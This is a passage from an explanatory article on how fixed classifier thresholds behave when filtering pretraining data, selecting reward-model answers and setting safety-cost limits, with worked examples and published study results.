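| Add a text to a set of harmful examples for training a new scorer | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

Wrongly filtering one harmless page out of a huge corpus does little damage, but including a harmless text among the harmful examples trains the new scorer to make the same error. A single threshold of 0.5 would be too high for filtering pages and too low for collecting harmful examples.

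The rule applies to the true probability, which nobody knows. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if all we have is a calibrated score, no rule does better than applying the same cut-off to it. Flores and colleagues point out that for a single decision, the score only has to be right at the cut-off, as long as texts scoring above it are more likely to be harmful and texts scoring below it are less likely. But a scorer used for all three decisions in the table has to be right at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8.

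Suppose the developer calibrated the scorer on data that was half harmful, then used it on web pages of which 5% are harmful, and nothing else changed. By the label-shift rule, a page that scores 0.1 has a 0.6% chance of being harmful. At that score there are about 171 harmless pages for every harmful one, but removing one harmful page is worth losing only nine harmless ones. The cut-off should be about 0.68, the score at which a page has a 10% chance of being harmful.

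Even a calibrated score is less useful than the true probability. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) also considers how much the true probabilities vary among items with the same score. In the earlier example, veiled insults (80% toxic) and friendly swearing (20% toxic) both scored 0.5. A cut-off of 0.3 would remove both, though it would be better to remove only the insults. Recalibration can't separate them because they have the same score.

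### Filtering training data

Many developers filter their *pretraining data*, the text from which a language model first learns. Three studies report their thresholds and the effects on the models. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (DeepMind, 2021) used Perspective to filter C4, a widely used collection of web pages. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) also filtered C4 with Perspective. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) built a classifier to remove technical biology text that could be relevant to biological weapons.

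| Study | Cut-offs | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* | 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 15%, 43%, 78% |
| Longpre and colleagues | 0.95, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 2%, 14%, 24%, 39% |
| O'Brien and colleagues (last stage of training) | 0.5, 0.0105 | 2%, 5% |

Even with the same scorer and corpus, the same cut-off can select very different amounts of text. Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of C4 at 0.5, but the DeepMind researchers found that only 0.6% of its documents scored 0.5 or more. One likely reason is that Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 that included the pages its creators had originally removed for containing words from a list of obscenities. High-scoring documents were also about 2.5 times as long as average, so they make up a larger share of the text than of the documents. The two studies may also have scored long pages differently.

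Filtering made DeepMind's models less toxic, at least according to Perspective. When the unfiltered model generated 25 continuations of each toxic prompt, at least one scored above 0.5 for 87% of prompts. With a filtering cut-off of 0.05, this fell to 41%. But the filtered model predicted web text only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its predictions got worse for all kinds of text, and they worsened more for text about women and ethnic minorities and for tweets in African-American English.

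Longpre and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters at each cut-off, then fine-tuned it to answer questions. The table shows how performance changed compared with no filtering, in percent:

| Cut-off | Wikipedia questions | Biomedical questions | Common-sense questions | Average over all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.7 | −2.1 | −2.9 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
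| 0.5 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | −3.8 | −2.5 | −1.3 | −2.7 |

Small differences may be noise, because the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training runs. Losing data probably doesn't fully explain the decline, since removing the *least* toxic 8% of C4 raised the average by 1.7%. The filters also made models worse at recognising toxic text.

A single threshold can also remove much more text from some sources than from others. Of the 22 sources in the Pile, books had the most profane and sexual text but also high predicted quality, so a toxicity filter would remove a lot of well-written text. When Longpre and colleagues left out the books, average question-answering performance fell by 2.7%.

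O'Brien and colleagues first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. Documents with at least two went to the classifier, which removed those scoring above 0.0105. The researchers picked that threshold because it removed about 5% of the data for the last stage of training. But if the score were a true probability, the cost rule would imply that missing a dangerous document was 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one.

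Their cut-off is also stricter for long documents, because the classifier splits these into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores too high. If every harmless chunk had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the cut-off, a document of ten such chunks would have about a 10% chance of removal.

The list of terms was much less precise on web pages than on a test set built from scientific papers. In the test set, 58% of the documents it flagged contained the targeted knowledge. A language model judged that only about 11% of about 75,000 flagged web pages did. Much of the difference probably comes from prevalence, since 43% of all documents in the test set contained it.

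Even so, removing harmless pages by mistake did little visible damage. When the researchers removed everything the list flagged, the average score on general benchmarks fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%, while the average on questions about the targeted biology fell from 39.7% to 29.9%. The remaining pages may have covered much of the same harmless material. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that filtering on this scale could have effects that standard benchmarks don't measure.

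### One threshold on two websites

Suppose a developer collects a million documents from a forum, where 10% are harmful, and a million from a medical site, where 0.5% are. The same threshold catches 90% of the harmful documents from each source. It also removes 5% of the harmless documents from the forum and 8% of those from the medical site, where words for drugs and injuries raise the harm scores.

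| | Forum | Medical site |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful documents removed | 90,000 | 4,500 |
| Harmless documents removed | 45,000 | 79,600 |
| Precision | 67% | 5% |
| Harmless documents lost per harmful one removed | 0.5 | 18 |

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the filter does more harm than good on the medical site. Suppose a false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss as 9. Without a filter, the 5,000 harmful documents add up to 45,000 units. With the filter, the 500 that remain account for 4,500 units and the harmless documents it removes account for 79,600, for a total of 84,100. On the forum, the same filter reduces the loss from 900,000 units to 135,000.

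A developer who pooled the two sites would see a precision of 43% and could easily overlook the problem. The filter would only be worth using on the medical site if a miss were at least 18 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true for knowledge about biological weapons, but probably not for rude language. Raising the threshold on the medical site might also work, because documents that score far above the current threshold are more likely to be harmful.

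### Which uses need an absolute score?

Later in training, developers score a chatbot's answers instead of web pages. Some uses of these scores only compare answers to the same prompt, while others need a score to mean the same thing for every prompt:

| Use | What the score has to get right |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of n answers | The order of the answers to each prompt |
| Training on advantages normalised within each prompt | The relative gaps between the answers to each prompt |
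| Keeping every answer above a reward cut-off | The level for every prompt |
| Stopping once an answer is good enough | The level for every prompt |
| Switching between a safety reward and a helpfulness reward | The level of the safety score for every prompt |
| Limiting the average safety cost | The level and scale for every prompt |

A prompt's offset doesn't change which answer is best. It also cancels in GRPO, which usually gives each answer an *advantage*:

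(reward − average reward for the prompt) / standard deviation of the rewards for the prompt

Multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by the same positive number doesn't change the advantages either. But other changes that preserve the order of the rewards can. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 give advantages of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, while rewards of 1, 2 and 10 give about −0.8, −0.6 and 1.4, so training now discourages the middle answer. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise, since rewards of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 give the same advantages as 1, 2 and 3.

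Balashankar and colleagues avoid this dependence on gaps by replacing rewards with ranks. They then reshape the ranks to suit how a service will use the chatbot, for example by picking the best of several answers. This improved win rates by 3% to 8% over existing methods.

A cut-off that applies to all prompts is riskier. Suppose a developer keeps every answer with a reward above 0 as training data, and because of score offsets between domains, 60% of limericks pass but only 10% of equally good tax answers do. If the prompts were split evenly between limericks and tax questions, the new training set would have six times as many limericks as tax answers, and the next model would get little training on tax questions.

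Picking the best of n answers requires only relative scores, but deciding how many answers to generate can require an absolute one. Rho and Lee describe a system that generates answers in small batches and stops when one passes the threshold for an acceptable answer, which is set at zero. In their test on film reviews, stopping early made the system over 22% faster on average. If zero were too low a threshold for tax questions, the system would stop at a bad answer.

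When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it used a fixed cut-off to combine a safety reward and a helpfulness reward. It used the safety reward if it had marked the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness reward otherwise. On Meta's own safety test set, 89% of the answers below this cut-off were unsafe, and 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. Both figures could differ for other kinds of prompts.

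Training on several tasks together can cause a similar problem even without a threshold. If maths rewards are 0 or 1 and writing rewards range from −10 to 10, dividing them all by the same standard deviation leaves the writing rewards with much more influence.

### What does zero mean in Safe RLHF?

Safe RLHF, a training method that researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harm. Annotators say which of two answers is more harmful, which only determines the difference between their costs. They also label each answer as harmful or safe, and these labels give zero its meaning. For an answer with cost C, the training loss includes

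−ln σ(C) if the answer is harmful, and −ln σ(−C) if it is safe

This is the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier, so a cost of zero should mean roughly a 50% chance that annotators would label the answer harmful.

The chatbot then learns to maximize reward while keeping its average cost below a limit, such as zero. The average can be below zero even when many answers are harmful. If one answer in five is harmful and has a cost of 4, and the other four have a cost of −1.5 each, the average is −0.4. Adding easy prompts whose answers have very low costs would reduce the average further without making any answer safer.

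Training enforces the limit by rewarding each answer with R − λC, where R is the helpfulness reward and C is the cost. λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below it. Suppose the cost model scores all answers to medical questions 2 points too high. This raises the average cost, which may raise λ. Because λ applies to every prompt, the error could make the chatbot too cautious about other subjects.

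The researchers trained the chatbot in three rounds and collected new labels on its answers between rounds. The new labels help the cost model keep up as the answers change, but they don't test whether zero means the same thing for unfamiliar kinds of prompts. None of the reward-model studies above tested this either. Guard models, which learn from similar labels, were often poorly calibrated on new datasets, so it would be risky to assume that zero keeps the same meaning.

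### When one scorer labels, filters and grades

Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Researchers also labeled new toxicity datasets with its scores, trained models on those labels and then graded the models with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this rewards a model for sharing Perspective's mistakes.

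Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are harmful. A scorer flags 80 of them and 50 harmless ones, and the developer removes everything it flagged. If the developer then measures toxicity with the same scorer and threshold, measured toxicity falls from 13% to zero. The actual share of harmful documents falls from 10% to 2.3%, because 20 remain among 870. Removing the 50 harmless documents also lowers measured toxicity.

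Training a chatbot on the filtered documents makes the connection less direct, but the same errors can return. If the scorer misses coded insults, they stay in the training data, and the scorer will probably miss them again when the chatbot repeats them. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of insults would together miss only 1%, but the same scorer used twice could still miss 10%.

DeepMind's researchers chose Perspective to filter their training data because it most closely matched the automatic evaluation. However, they used a different classifier to filter the models' outputs and also had people rate the results. Among the most heavily filtered model's passages that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay", which suggests that many were false alarms. By Perspective's scores, this model had a 22% chance of writing something toxic after tweets in African-American English and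 a 14% chance after tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters found average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, with no clear difference.

Using a different filter doesn't remove every problem if Perspective still scores the outputs. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) filtered data by the probability a language model assigned to certain harmful phrases following each text. But its evaluation used Perspective both to label the prompts and to score the outputs. It also treated a score above 0.5 as a more than 50% chance of harm, on the grounds that Perspective was calibrated. The human ratings at DeepMind showed that this assumption can be wrong for text written by language models.

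### The case for a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold is easy to apply to billions of documents. It needs no labels from each source and no decision about whether a forum thread on medicine counts as forum text or medical text. It also leaves less room for a developer to try different thresholds until the results look good.

Outsiders can check a fixed threshold if the developer publishes it along with the scorer. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers don't release their filtering scripts. The report for Google's Gemma, for example, mentions heuristics and classifiers but gives few details. Separate thresholds for dozens of sources would give developers more to document.

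A fixed threshold also makes comparisons easier. If two developers apply the same version of a scorer to the same test texts, a difference in the share flagged comes from the scores, not from the choice of threshold.

Later stages, such as safety training or an output filter, may prevent a chatbot from repeating harmful text that a filter left in its training data. They can't restore harmless text that the filter removed, although a chatbot can sometimes look it up. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use the missing biology when the prompt contained it, which would help both a doctor and someone trying to build a weapon.

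A fixed threshold is therefore easiest to defend when it removes only a small share of each source and wrongly removed texts are easy to replace, and harder to defend when sources differ as much as the forum and the medical site do.

### What the alternatives cost

**A threshold for each source** can account for differences in prevalence and error rates, but it needs labels from every source. People would have to read about 40,000 randomly chosen documents from the medical site to find 200 harmful ones. Sampling by score band would reduce that number.

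**Removing a fixed share of each source** needs no labels, and a strictly increasing change to the scores doesn't affect it. But it doesn't account for how many harmful documents each source contains. Removing the top-scoring 5% would take 50,000 documents from each site. At least 50,000 harmful documents would stay in the forum data, and at least 45,000 of the documents removed from the medical site would be harmless.

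**Human review near the threshold** can correct borderline decisions, but not at the scale of pretraining. The term list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 8.4% of 410 million documents, or about 35 million. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 575,000 hours. Review is more practical for the much smaller datasets used later in training, but even there it misses confident errors, which are common with guard models.

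Using several scorers can reduce false alarms if they make different mistakes. In the last stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues compared removing everything their list flagged with removing only what the classifier also flagged. Adding the classifier lowered the share of data removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The average score on the biology they targeted rose only from 29.9% to 30.4%, while the average on general benchmarks rose from 55.5% to 57.9%, mostly because of a single benchmark. Even when they used both steps throughout training, filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

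Different scorers can also have different biases. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested filters on sentences that mention people. A list of offensive words removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men, while Perspective removed only 0.13% and 0.11%. Removing text that either filter flags would keep nearly all of the word list's bias, and removing only text that both flag would remove almost nothing.

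The best way to combine scorers can also depend on the source. Suppose the developer in the earlier example adds a second scorer with the same error rates but independent mistakes, and the filter removes only documents that both flag. On the medical site, the filter then removes about 6,400 harmless documents instead of 79,600, and the total cost falls from 84,100 units to about 14,900, compared with 45,000 without a filter. On the forum, the filter misses 19,000 harmful documents instead of 10,000, so the total cost rises from 135,000 units to about 173,000.
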